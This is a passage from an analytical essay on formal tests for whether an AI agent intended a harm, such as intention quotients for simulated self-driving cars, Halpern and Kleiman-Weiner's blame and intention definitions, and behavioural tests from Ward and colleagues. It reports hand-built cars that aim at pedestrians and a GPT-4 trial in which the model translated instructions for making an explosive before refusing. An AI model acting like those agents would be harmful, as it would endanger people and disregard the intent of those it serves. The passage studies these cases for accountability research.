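With 21 traces, both averages meet their thresholds, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues conclude that the car shows evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. The quotient had already passed 0.75 after the first batch, so the other 15 scenarios were needed only to raise the average agency.

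### Three policies on the same trace

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also scored two other cars on the same trace. They describe one on their poster as driving as fast as possible with very little care for the pedestrian's safety, and the other as driving safely. On the slippery road of the original crash, all three driving policies lead to similar collision risks. On a drier road with a clear view, the risks differ widely, and the researchers point out that even one such scenario can be enough to tell the policies apart.

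| Car | Traces scored | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

(The first row differs slightly from the earlier results for 21 traces, presumably because it comes from a single run.)

This study is the best argument for combining the questions. Someone who examined only the original crash could reach no conclusion about any of the cars, but adding the scenarios produced scores that ranked the cars correctly, with wide gaps between them.

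The verdict of "not enough evidence" on the reckless car is odd, because the car's quotient seemed to have settled at about 0.53 after 100 traces, and more scenarios were unlikely to change it. That verdict would fit a score that was still changing, but here there was plenty of evidence, and it pointed to a car that neither sought nor avoided the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba himself suggests that recklessness and negligence show up as mid-range quotients, especially in counterfactual scenarios. The method could easily have a separate verdict for a score that has settled in the middle.

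An average would not be enough to reach that verdict, because different policies can have the same average. Suppose a car tries to hit pedestrians whenever a truck hides them from witnesses, and otherwise protects them. If half of the scenarios include the truck, the car's quotient might be 1 in those and 0 in the rest. Its average would then be 0.5, close to the reckless car's. But under the Model Penal Code a conditional purpose normally still counts as a purpose, so the two cars should not get the same grade. A plot of the scores for every scenario would show the difference, and the researchers publish one for their three cars.

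### A verdict on the policy or on the collision?

The extra scenarios raised the average agency from 0.18 to 0.50, but the car's agency in the original crash is still 0.18. Neither the paper nor the thesis separates the evidence from the generated scenarios from the evidence from the original crash, but the published averages make this possible. Assuming a plain average, the 20 generated scenarios have a quotient of about 0.85 and an agency of about 0.52, and they almost entirely determine the verdict. If the car had driven as safely as possible throughout the original crash, its quotient there would have been 0 instead of 0.73. The average over all 21 traces would fall only from 0.84 to 0.81, and the verdict would still be that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

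The loop provides evidence that this policy makes collisions likely when it has enough control, but it doesn't show that the policy's aim explains this particular collision. A driver who hopes to run someone over can still hit a pedestrian purely because of ice. Cano Córdoba describes the method as a way to understand an agent's behaviour in a concrete sequence of events more than the agent in general, but each added scenario makes the evidence more about the agent in general.

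A decent reply is that the same program was driving in every case, and a car that tries to hit people on dry roads probably doesn't stop trying on wet ones. The scenarios also keep the positions and speeds of the original crash, so they don't test the program in wholly unrelated circumstances. The original quotient of 0.73 points in the same direction as the rest. The inference would be much weaker if that quotient were near 0, and a more careful rule would withhold the verdict when the original crash and the scenarios point to different conclusions.

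*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes a stricter approach to the same problem. Under its definition, an agent can intend an outcome in one setting but not in another. In one example, a recommender algorithm that shows addictive content intends the user to watch, except in a setting where the user would watch whatever it showed. By analogy, a car that tries to hit pedestrians would not intend a collision that would happen under any policy, even though it intends collisions in other settings. This definition also compares the agent's policy with a chosen set of reference policies, so it doesn't avoid the dispute over which alternatives are fair.

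The distinction may matter less for the controller, as with the pathological car at the junction. But a court deciding whether the company caused this pedestrian's injuries needs a finding about this collision. Any report should therefore list the two sets of scores separately: 0.73 with an agency of 0.18 for the crash, and about 0.85 with an agency of 0.52 for the scenarios.

### Which scenarios count

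Every scenario has to end in a collision. When the computer varies only background conditions, this rule excludes nothing, since the car and pedestrian keep their original positions and the original trace ended in a collision. It matters when an investigator uses distances instead. (The printed formula for that technique applies the rule to the last state of the original trace, which always satisfies it. This is probably another misprint.)

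The cautious car's quotient of 0.14 shows that the rule doesn't automatically make a car look guilty, but the rule can hide evidence that a fault is narrow. For example, a car might drive carefully except when a pedestrian steps out from the right at a certain distance, where a software bug makes it accelerate. If every scenario repeats the original positions, the bug affects all of them and the quotient is high. The method leaves out scenarios in which someone steps out from the left and the car stops, which would show that the car doesn't generally aim at people.

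Cano Córdoba discusses a similar fault, in which a car misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80 and speeds up. He accepts that his method may count this as intentional speeding, but argues that the flaw is systematic and, for other road users, "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding. This reasonably describes the danger on roads with those signs. But whether two cars are functionally equivalent depends on which situations the investigator compares. In the scenarios above, the car with the acceleration bug behaves like a car that tries to hit people, but in others it behaves quite differently.

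Cano Córdoba and colleagues also allow an investigator to favour scenarios with high agency. This is a sensible way to find informative cases, and it doesn't directly raise or lower the quotient, because agency is the same for every car in a given situation. However, it makes the agency threshold a weaker test, because passing it then mainly shows that the investigator succeeded in picking high-agency scenarios.

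Judging by the published figures, something like this may have happened in the study. The researchers report sampling uniformly from the ranges, so each batch should have had roughly the same average agency. But the running averages of 0.33, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.50 imply an average of about 0.36 for the first five scenarios and about 0.57 for each later batch. That gap is far larger than the reported variation between runs. After 100 traces, the average had reached 0.64. The researchers don't explain the rise. The later batches may have included more high-agency scenarios, or the sampling may have differed from the description in some other way.

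Averaging agency has a more basic problem. If the generated scenarios average 0.57, adding enough of them will always bring the overall average above 0.5, whatever happened in the original crash. A collision on sheet ice with an agency of 0 would pass the threshold after eight such scenarios. The threshold therefore cannot rule out a verdict about a crash that the car had no power to prevent.

### When the sampling stops

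The loop checks the averages after every batch and stops as soon as they support a verdict. If a policy's long-run quotient lies just outside a threshold, the estimated quotient therefore has many chances to cross that threshold by luck.

Suppose agency is always high enough, and each batch of scenarios has an average quotient of either 0.8 or 0.6, with equal probability. The long-run average is 0.7, below the 0.75 needed to find evidence of intention, so the correct verdict is that there isn't enough evidence. An investigator who scores 20 batches and checks the overall average once at the end will wrongly find evidence of intention about 2% of the time. An investigator who checks the running average after every batch, and stops as soon as it reaches 0.75, will do so about 58% of the time. Most of those errors come from the first batch, which has a 50% chance of averaging 0.8.

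This probably didn't affect the verdict on the car that tried to hit the pedestrian, because its average quotient was above 0.75 at every check after the first batch and varied little between runs. The risk is greater for borderline cars, which the parties are also most likely to argue about. Investigators can avoid the problem by choosing the number of scenarios in advance and scoring all of them before looking at the averages. If they want the option of stopping early, they can require a higher quotient at the early checks.

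### Choosing the ranges and thresholds

The researchers centred most of their ranges on the original values, which is a fair starting point, but the ranges are wide. The slippery stretch was 25 metres long in the original crash and can be anywhere from 5 to 45 metres long in the scenarios. At the lowest value for slipperiness, the road isn't slippery at all.

Cano Córdoba notes agency is generally highest when the slippery stretch is short, the road has more grip, the truck is gone and the pedestrian pays little attention to the car. Most of these changes remove the features that made the original crash hard to avoid. An investigator who kept the truck and allowed only small changes in grip would probably find low agency again and reach no verdict, while one who started with dry roads and clear views could reach a verdict quickly. Both could claim to be studying nearby scenarios, and the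 method gives no rule for deciding between them.

Uniform sampling is also a choice, and it gives a road without ice as much weight as a road with severe ice, however often each occurs. This is defensible for finding out what a car is trying to do, because a rare situation can be the most revealing. It would be misleading for estimating how dangerous the car is in normal use.

The verdicts also change with the thresholds. The table below applies four sets of thresholds to the three cars' final scores. The first set is from the study, and the other three are illustrative. Where an illustrative set gives no verdict, the loop would keep sampling unless it had reached its limit.

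| Quotient thresholds | Agency threshold | Tries to hit | Reckless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | Intentional | No verdict | Not intentional |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.5 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.5 | Intentional | Intentional | Not intentional |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.6 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The study's verdicts are fairly robust: with agency at 0.5, they stay the same for any upper threshold from 0.54 to 0.86 and any lower threshold from 0.14 to 0.52. Near the edges of these ranges, chance can change a verdict. For example, with an upper threshold of 0.85, the car that tried to hit the pedestrian is above the threshold in one set of results (0.86) and below it in the other (0.84), although both figures come from 21 traces.

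Strict thresholds pose a particular problem in criminal cases. A court might want an upper threshold of 0.9. The researchers designed this car to hit the pedestrian, yet its quotient was only 0.86, perhaps because it also had to reach the end of the street. Requiring a quotient close to 1 would protect innocent controllers but would also clear many policies that aim at harm.

Any dispute over which policies are admissible also affects every scenario. If the parties disagree about excluding cars that stop with no pedestrian nearby, they disagree about all 21 scores, and generating more scenarios won't settle the dispute.

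### Making the verdict harder to manipulate

Defenders of the method can point out that people conducting inquiries make the same kinds of choices and usually leave them implicit. An expert witness who testifies that a careful driver would have stopped has also picked a comparison and a set of conditions. With this method, the investigator has to write these choices down, and the other side can rerun the analysis with different ones. In the study, analyzing 21 traces took a little over five minutes on an ordinary processor, so testing several sets of ranges would be quick.

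The advance agreement that Cano Córdoba recommends for thresholds should also cover the ranges, the way of averaging, the number of scenarios and any preference for high agency. Better still, a regulator could fix these choices for each type of crash before any crash occurs. Once the parties know the original scores, each can work out which ranges would help its case.

Agreement in advance prevents the parties from choosing settings to suit their case, but it doesn't make the settings correct. The investigator should also report how the verdict varies with the settings. If a car gets a high quotient on wet and dry roads, with and without the truck, the choice of range hardly matters. If the quotient is high only on dry roads, the investigator should report that and leave the court to decide how much it reveals about a crash on ice.

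Some of the limits that Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge are harder to fix. The method needs an accurate model of everything relevant to the crash, which often doesn't exist, though they are optimistic that realistic simulators will help. It also needs the agent to be expressed as a policy in that model, so if the agent is a neural network, someone must first translate its behaviour into a policy, at least for the states that matter. Calculating exact probabilities takes a lot of computation in larger models, and estimating them from sampled runs takes less but is less precise. The method also doesn't account for the agent's beliefs.

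The study is a demonstration with one invented crash and three handmade policies. Cano Córdoba writes that the results agree with how he and his colleagues designed the agents, and that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's own judgements of what the agents intended. That would show whether the quotient matches ordinary usage, but people can misjudge a machine's purpose too. A blind test would also be useful. One team would train many cars with different goals and faults, and another would score them without knowing which is which. The proportion of wrong verdicts would give courts an estimate of how often the method mistakes a faulty car for a malicious one, which the current study cannot provide.

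## The third view: intention depends on what the agent believed and wanted

Two automated vans face the same choice on the same street. The collision risk is 0.3 if a van speeds and 0.05 if it drives slowly. Both vans speed. If these are the only admissible policies, each van's agency is 0.25, and its intention quotient is 1 because it could not have made a collision more likely.

One van is a courier. It values a fast trip at 10, a slow trip at 4 and a collision at −10. The other is an aggressor, which values the same three things at −2, 0 and +20. Each van picks the action with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

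| Van | Speeding | Driving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 | 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 |
| Aggressor | −2 + 0.3 × 20 = 4 | 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1 |

The collision probabilities are the same for both vans, but the courier speeds despite the risk of a collision, while the aggressor speeds because of it. This is roughly the Model Penal Code's distinction between recklessness and purpose.

On the third view, an investigator has to ask what the agent believed as well as what it wanted. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and his driving killed him, but he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

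Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this view into mathematics. They define blame and intention relative to an epistemic state $(\Pr, \mathcal{K}, \mathbf{u})$, which has three parts:

- $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of causal settings that the agent considers possible. A causal setting is a structural causal model with its chance terms filled in, so each action has one definite result.
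- $\Pr$ is the probability the agent gives to each setting before it acts.
- $\mathbf{u}$ is the agent's utility function, which gives a value to every complete way that things could turn out.

For the vans, we can picture 20 equally likely settings. Speeding leads to a collision in six of them, and driving slowly in one.

### Blame, allowing for cost

Blameworthiness starts from the alternatives question. Let $a$ be the action taken, $a'$ an alternative and $\varphi$ the harmful outcome. The difference that the choice made is

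$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr([A=a]\varphi) - \Pr([A=a']\varphi)\big),$$

where $A$ is the variable for the agent's action and $\Pr([A=a]\varphi)$ is the probability of $\varphi$ if the agent does $a$. For both vans, $\delta$ is $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$.

This isn't enough on its own, because some alternatives ask too much. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, his choice made all the difference to Tom's death, but few people would blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the blame when the alternative costs more than the action taken:

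$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\big)}{N}.$$

Here $c(a)$ is the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as effort, time or danger. $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs, and whoever is judging chooses it. The larger $N$ is, the less cost reduces the blame. The degree of blameworthiness for $\varphi$ is the highest value of $db_N$ over all the alternatives.

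Driving slowly would have cost the courier 6, the difference between its two trips. With $N = 12$, its blame is $0.25 \times 6/12 = 0.125$. The aggressor dislikes speeding for its own sake, so driving slowly would have cost it nothing, and its blame is the full 0.25. Suppose the courier also had a medium speed available, with a collision risk of 0.1 and a cost of only 1. Its blame would then rise to $0.2 \times 11/12 = 0.18$, because it passed up a much safer speed that had a low cost.

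If the controller had built the courier to value a fast trip at 15 instead of 10, the cost of driving slowly would be 11 and the blame would fall to 0.02. But valuing speed more shouldn't reduce the courier's blame. The obvious remedy is to set the cost of the delay at what a reasonable person would accept.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar correction for beliefs. They would judge blame by the probabilities a person should have had, even when the person sincerely believed something else. For example, a driver who has had several beers may think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may think a drug is safe.

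### Intention: would it still have acted that way?

An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To make this exact, let $O$ be a set of outcome variables, such as whether there is a collision. For each setting $k$ in $\mathcal{K}$, let $w_k(a)$ be what happens if the agent does $a$. Let $w_k(a', O_a)$ be what happens if the agent does $a'$ but the variables in $O$ take the values that $a$ would have given them. The two expected utilities are

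$$EU(a) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \Pr(k)\,\mathbf{u}\big(w_k(a)\big), \qquad EU(a' \mid O_a) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \Pr(k)\,\mathbf{u}\big(w_k(a', O_a)\big).$$

The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$, which contains $O$ and possibly other outcomes, meets two conditions:

1. With $O'$ fixed, some alternative is at least as good: $EU(a) \leq \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \mid O'_a)$.
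2. With any smaller part $O^*$ of $O'$ fixed, $a$ is still strictly better: $EU(a) > \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \mid O^*_a)$.

The reference set $REF(a)$ contains the alternatives that the investigator compares with $a$. Under condition 1, fixing $O'$ removes the agent's reason for doing $a$. Condition 2 excludes anything that wasn't part of that reason.

In the van example, this test holds the collisions fixed at the ones that speeding would cause, so the risk is 0.3 at either speed. Driving slowly is then worth $4 - 3 = 1$ to the courier. Speeding is still worth 7, so the courier still speeds, which means it did not intend to affect whether there was a collision. For the aggressor, driving slowly is now worth $0 + 6 = 6$, compared with 4 for speeding. It would no longer speed, so the collision was its reason for speeding. The same test shows that the courier sped to arrive early. If it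 could arrive early at either speed, driving slowly would be worth $10 - 0.5 = 9.5$, and it would slow down.

A second definition identifies which result the agent wanted. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a lung because nothing else could save a patient with cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that the agent intended to affect $O$, that it considered the particular result possible, and that no other possible result had a higher expected utility. The aggressor meets all three requirements for intending a collision.

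The courier's collision is a side effect, but that doesn't clear the courier. The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent, which is close to the Code's "purpose". An agent can know that it will cause harm without intending it in this sense, like the driver who speeds through a crowd to catch a ferry. An investigator who has the agent's epistemic state can also check for this knowledge by looking at how likely the agent thought the harm was. A belief near 1 suggests knowledge, the courier's 0.3 suggests recklessness, and a carelessly low belief suggests negligence. The best argument for the third view is that it lets an investigator distinguish every grade of fault in the Code, whereas the intention quotient gives both vans the same score.

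### How much depends on the model

Suppose the aggressor values the fast trip at 1 instead of −2. Speeding is now worth 7. If the collisions are held fixed, driving slowly is worth 6, so the aggressor would speed anyway, and condition 1 fails for the collision alone. That seems wrong, because the aggressor still wants to hit someone.

This is why the definition allows $O'$ to include other outcomes. If the model has a separate variable for the thrill of speeding, the investigator can fix the thrill and the collision together. Driving slowly is then also worth 7, and fixing either outcome alone would not be enough, so the van intends both. If the investigator leaves the thrill out of the model, the van appears only to have taken a risk.

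Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. A lawyer for the aggressor's controller could use the first model to argue that the van intended the impact but not the injury.

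Bringing in beliefs and aims doesn't end the argument over which alternatives belong in the reference set. In another of their examples, a philanthropist funds a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, when he could have funded one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. If the reference set includes the other programme, he intends only to help the schools, because he would switch to that programme if the 5 schools were guaranteed support either way. If the set includes only doing nothing, he intends to help both. The second answer is the natural one, but it requires leaving out a real alternative.

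### Intention in a particular run

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues point out that the second definition counts only the best possible result as intended. Suppose the aggressor values a light collision at 20 and a severe one at 30, and speeding could cause either. If a light collision happens, the definition implies that the aggressor didn't intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a similar problem. They remark that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" for a risky action, and that it may then make sense to count all the reasonably good results.

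The solution is to fix an outcome only in some settings. Ward and colleagues use causal influence models, which are structural causal models that mark some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. In their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if that setting belongs to a smallest set of settings in which fixing the outcome would make another policy at least as good as the agent's own.

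Suppose that, in the aggressor's 20 numbered settings, speeding causes a collision in settings 1 to 6 and driving slowly causes one only in setting 1. Fixing the collision in setting 1 changes nothing, because driving slowly already causes one there. Fixing it in any of the other five adds $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ to the value of driving slowly, which starts at 1. Speeding is worth 4, so fixing the collisions in any three of those five settings makes driving slowly worth as much and removes the reason to speed. The aggressor therefore intentionally causes the collisions in settings 2 to 6, but not the one in setting 1.

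That is a verdict on a single run, which the quotient can't give. However, an investigator has to know which kind of setting the crash happened in. If driving slowly led to a collision in setting 7 instead, the aggressor would have intended all six of its collisions. The MDP doesn't determine how the two sets of collisions overlap, so this definition has the same difficulty as replaying a run with the same luck.

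Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. So if collisions don't affect the van's utility, even indirectly, the van can't have intended one. Meeting both conditions doesn't prove intention, though, since the courier's utility depends on collisions only because it wants to avoid them.

### A test from behaviour alone

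Nobody can read off the utilities of a trained system as we did for the vans. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. In symbols, the agent intended the outcome if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\text{fixed}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a causal model of the real surroundings, and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{fixed}}$ is the same model with the outcome fixed. $\Gamma$ gives the policy the agent adopts in each model. As before, the investigator must fix no more outcomes and settings than necessary. This is a form of the other-situations question about one particular difference. If the collision risk were the same at both speeds, the courier would keep speeding and the aggressor would slow down.

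They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent adopts the best possible policy after every such change, and switches policies only for a strict gain. Real systems don't meet this standard, but the test can still be informative. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, it carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, its reason for going to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

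The test can also mislead. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This is consistent with the model having intended to get the user medical attention. But in another trial, the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 meant to teach the user to make explosives.

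The model may not have identified the text until the user named it, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the extra sentence may have made the model give harm more weight relative to helpfulness. In either case, the researchers changed more than the outcome, because they set the outcome by telling the agent something. An investigator who tests a car by altering its sensor readings runs the same risk.

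### Can a system without a model of the world intend anything?

Many agents that learn by trial and error are "model-free", meaning they have no representation of what their actions lead to and look up an action for each state. It is odd to say that such an agent believes speeding may cause a collision, or that it has any beliefs to put into an epistemic state.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free agents can still have intent. They point out that people act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. They then use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the result can stand in for wanting it. Training made the agent more likely to choose actions that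 tended to produce the result, and this history can stand in for the belief and for acting on it.

They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, and offer another of Duff's tests, which asks whether the agent would see the action as a failure if the result didn't occur. Many trained agents keep a running estimate of future reward, so an investigator could look for something like disappointment. When speeding, the courier expects a reward of 7 and the aggressor expects 4. If they miss everyone, the courier gets 10 and the aggressor gets −2, so only the aggressor does worse than expected. This is a good test for wanting, but not quite for intending, since a van could welcome a collision and still be speeding only to arrive on time.

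Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment it was trained in. An investigator would therefore need to ask the controller for the training data or simulator as well as the program. Such records do seem to matter, since the rewards were the only way anyone knew the purposes of the three junction cars that Judson and colleagues trained. But a reward is imperfect evidence of an aim. The CoinRun designers set the task of collecting the coin, but the agent learned to run to the end of the level.

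### Inferring beliefs and desires from movement

Another approach is to train a second system to infer what an agent believes and wants. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians, which walk around a map with 24 destinations such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. A neural network uses a pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate what the pedestrian prefers and which places it believes are open. The network then predicts the pedestrian's destination from those estimates and the start of the current walk.

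Because the estimates are explicit, a researcher can edit them. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred preferences halfway through a walk with a preference for one kind of place, such as places to eat, raised the predicted probability of going to that kind of place by about 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones.

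These edits show that the network responds sensibly, but not that a pedestrian would respond the same way. To check this, Doering and colleagues gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited state of mind and let the simulator choose its destination. The network's first choice matched that destination in 6–22% of cases, and its top five included it in 33–47%. Random guesses would score about 4% and 21%. The best figures came from edits to desires, while after edits to beliefs the first choice matched in only 6–9% of cases. A court could hardly rely on scores like these, although even a perfect network would often miss because the simulator chooses each destination partly by chance.

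The belief estimates were also weak. The network correctly identified whether the agent believed a place was open or closed for about 76% of places, but guessing "open" every time would have scored about 86%, though that guess would never find a false belief and the network found some. Removing the belief estimates from the network left its predictions of the destination almost as good, so a system can predict what an agent will do without getting the agent's beliefs right.

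The conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the pedestrians' beliefs and preferences themselves and used them to train the network. A driving program comes with no such labels, and Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone would be enough to recover beliefs and preferences.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

They also state the main objection to the third view, which is that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. The vans show why. Let $g$ be how much more a van values a fast trip than a slow one, $d$ the extra collision risk that it believes speeding brings, and $v$ the value it gives to a collision. It speeds if $g + dv$ is above 0. An investigator who sees a van speed learns only that, and there are at least three quite different explanations:

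| Van | $g$ | $d$ | $v$ | $g + dv$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 6 | 0.25 | −10 | 3.5 |
| Aggressor | −2 | 0.25 | 20 | 3 |
| Careful but mistaken | 6 | 0 | −1,000 | 6 |

The third van would do almost anything to avoid a collision but mistakenly believes that speeding adds no risk. If that mistake was careless, the van's grade of fault is negligence, so the same act can fall under any of three grades.

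Supporters of the third view can answer that an investigator isn't limited to the one act. Making the collision risk equal at both speeds removes $dv$ from the sum, so what the van does next depends only on $g$. The aggressor slows down and the other two don't. To find out whether the collision was the van's purpose, nobody has to work out the full set of beliefs and desires. (An aggressor who also enjoys speeding would need a further test, with the enjoyment fixed too.)

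Separating recklessness from negligence is harder. Another van might value a collision at −100 but always believe the risk is a tenth of what it is. Its $dv$ would be −2.5, the same as the courier's, and the two would make the same choice in every trade-off between time and risk, even though the courier knows the risk it is taking and the other van underestimates it. Their choices would differ only when risk estimates didn't affect them. If each had to choose between a certain collision and a delay it valued at −50, the courier would crash and the other van would wait, provided it recognised the collision as certain.

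Ward and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an agent able to act almost optimally under many changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximately correct causal model of them. This could help narrow down the agent's beliefs, but only if the investigator already knows its aims, because what counts as optimal depends on those aims. The van that underestimates risk behaves exactly like a well-informed van that gives less weight to avoiding collisions.

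Outside evidence may be more useful. Doering and colleagues suggest looking for events that change agents' beliefs at a known time. If travellers change their route only after a closure is announced, they probably believed until then that the way was open. An investigator could similarly check whether a fleet of vans slowed down after an update corrected its risk estimates. If it did, the old estimates were part of the reason the vans were speeding.

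If there is no such evidence, the investigator can still assess blame without determining what the van believed. Using the probabilities it should have had, the van that underestimates risk raised the probability of a collision by 0.25, as much as the courier did.

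## Whether an agent that could not have avoided the harm can still be at fault

Suppose a self-driving car accelerates into a crossing and hits a pedestrian. The road conditions and the car's program can vary independently. The road may be dry, so that braking would have stopped the car in time, or covered in ice, so that the car would have hit the pedestrian whatever its program did. The program may drive at pedestrians whenever it has a chance of hitting them, or it may be an ordinary program with a fault that makes it accelerate when low sun shines on a red light.

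If an investigator applies each view of intention on its own, the answers are:

| Case | Compare it with its alternatives | Test it in other situations | Ask what it believed and wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, hunter | Evidence of intention | Harmful purpose | Intended the collision |
| Dry road, ordinary program | Evidence of intention | No harmful purpose | Did not intend it |
| Ice, hunter | Not enough evidence | Harmful purpose | Depends on whether it knew about the ice |
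| Ice, ordinary program | Not enough evidence | No harmful purpose | Did not intend it |

The result of the comparison with alternatives depends only on the road, while the results of tests in other situations depend only on the program. So the two methods must disagree about an ordinary program on a dry road and a hunter program on an icy one.

The ordinary program on the dry road is the easier case. It accelerated when braking would have saved the pedestrian, so its intention quotient is close to 1. But it stops at red lights whenever the sun is higher, and it is hard to believe that its purpose depends on the height of the sun. The tests are a better guide to purpose here than the quotient. The controller can still be at fault, though, because a better program would have avoided the harm. The fault is probably carelessness in design or testing.

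The hunter on ice is a harder case. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would withhold judgement about both the hunter and the ordinary program on ice, as they did at first about their invented crash, where agency was only 0.18. But someone who has watched the hunter chase people across dry car parks will feel that treating the two programs alike misses something.

### Frankfurt's counterexample

Philosophers have argued for decades about cases like the hunter on ice, usually with people in place of cars. They disagree about the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false, though nearly everyone on both sides of the free will debate had accepted it.

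Frankfurt starts with a man called Jones, who decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only because of his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A critic can object that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

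Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before one choice and never before the other. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would make him decide on it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him for that reason.

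Without Black, everything in the story would happen exactly as before. Frankfurt concludes that Jones's lack of alternatives is irrelevant to his responsibility, because it explains neither why he acted nor "what, in other circumstances, he might have done". The second of these is nearly the same as the other-situations question. Frankfurt replaces the old principle with the claim that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise".

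The same example can be applied to a car. Suppose a saboteur fits the hunter with a device that would turn any braking command into acceleration. On a dry road, the hunter accelerates at a pedestrian without issuing a braking command, so the device never acts. With the device fitted, every policy ends in a collision, so the highest and lowest collision probabilities are both 1 and agency is 0. Without it, agency and the quotient would both be close to 1. Adding a device that never acts therefore changes the verdict from "intentional" to "not enough evidence".

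A defender of agency can fairly answer that it measures the strength of the evidence and was never meant as a condition of blame. But the evidence in this case is strong, because the program had no information about the device and chose to accelerate when it could have tried to brake. The best repair is to calculate agency for the surroundings the program was built to expect, which don't include the device. This changes the situation but keeps the program the same, so the comparison with alternatives now depends on an answer to the other-situations question.

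Agency is also 0 on the ice, but the causes are different. With the idle device, the program's command drove the car into the pedestrian. On the ice, the wheels spin uselessly and the car slides into the pedestrian just as it would have with the brakes on. The law may treat these cases very differently, but the MDP gives the same risks for both, so an investigator needs a causal model to tell them apart.

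### Whether some alternative remains

Many philosophers still defend the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) surveys their replies, several of which apply to programs in unexpected ways.

In an older example, from John Locke, a sleeping man is carried into a room where he finds someone he longs to see. He stays willingly, unaware that the door is locked. A defender of the principle can say that the man is responsible for deciding to stay, which he could have avoided, but not for staying, which he couldn't. Similarly, the hunter on ice could not have avoided the collision, but it had other commands available, so the defender can fault it for the command but not for the collision.

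Frankfurt's example blocks this move because Black controls the decision as well as the act. Some defenders reply that Jones still had a small alternative, known as a "flicker of freedom", because he could have failed to make the decision *on his own*. Frankfurt's allies answer that in this alternative Jones does nothing and Black does something to him, and it is hard to see how that could make Jones responsible. They seem to be right about responsibility, but the flicker is still valuable evidence, because an investigator could use a good log to tell whether the command came from the program or from the device.

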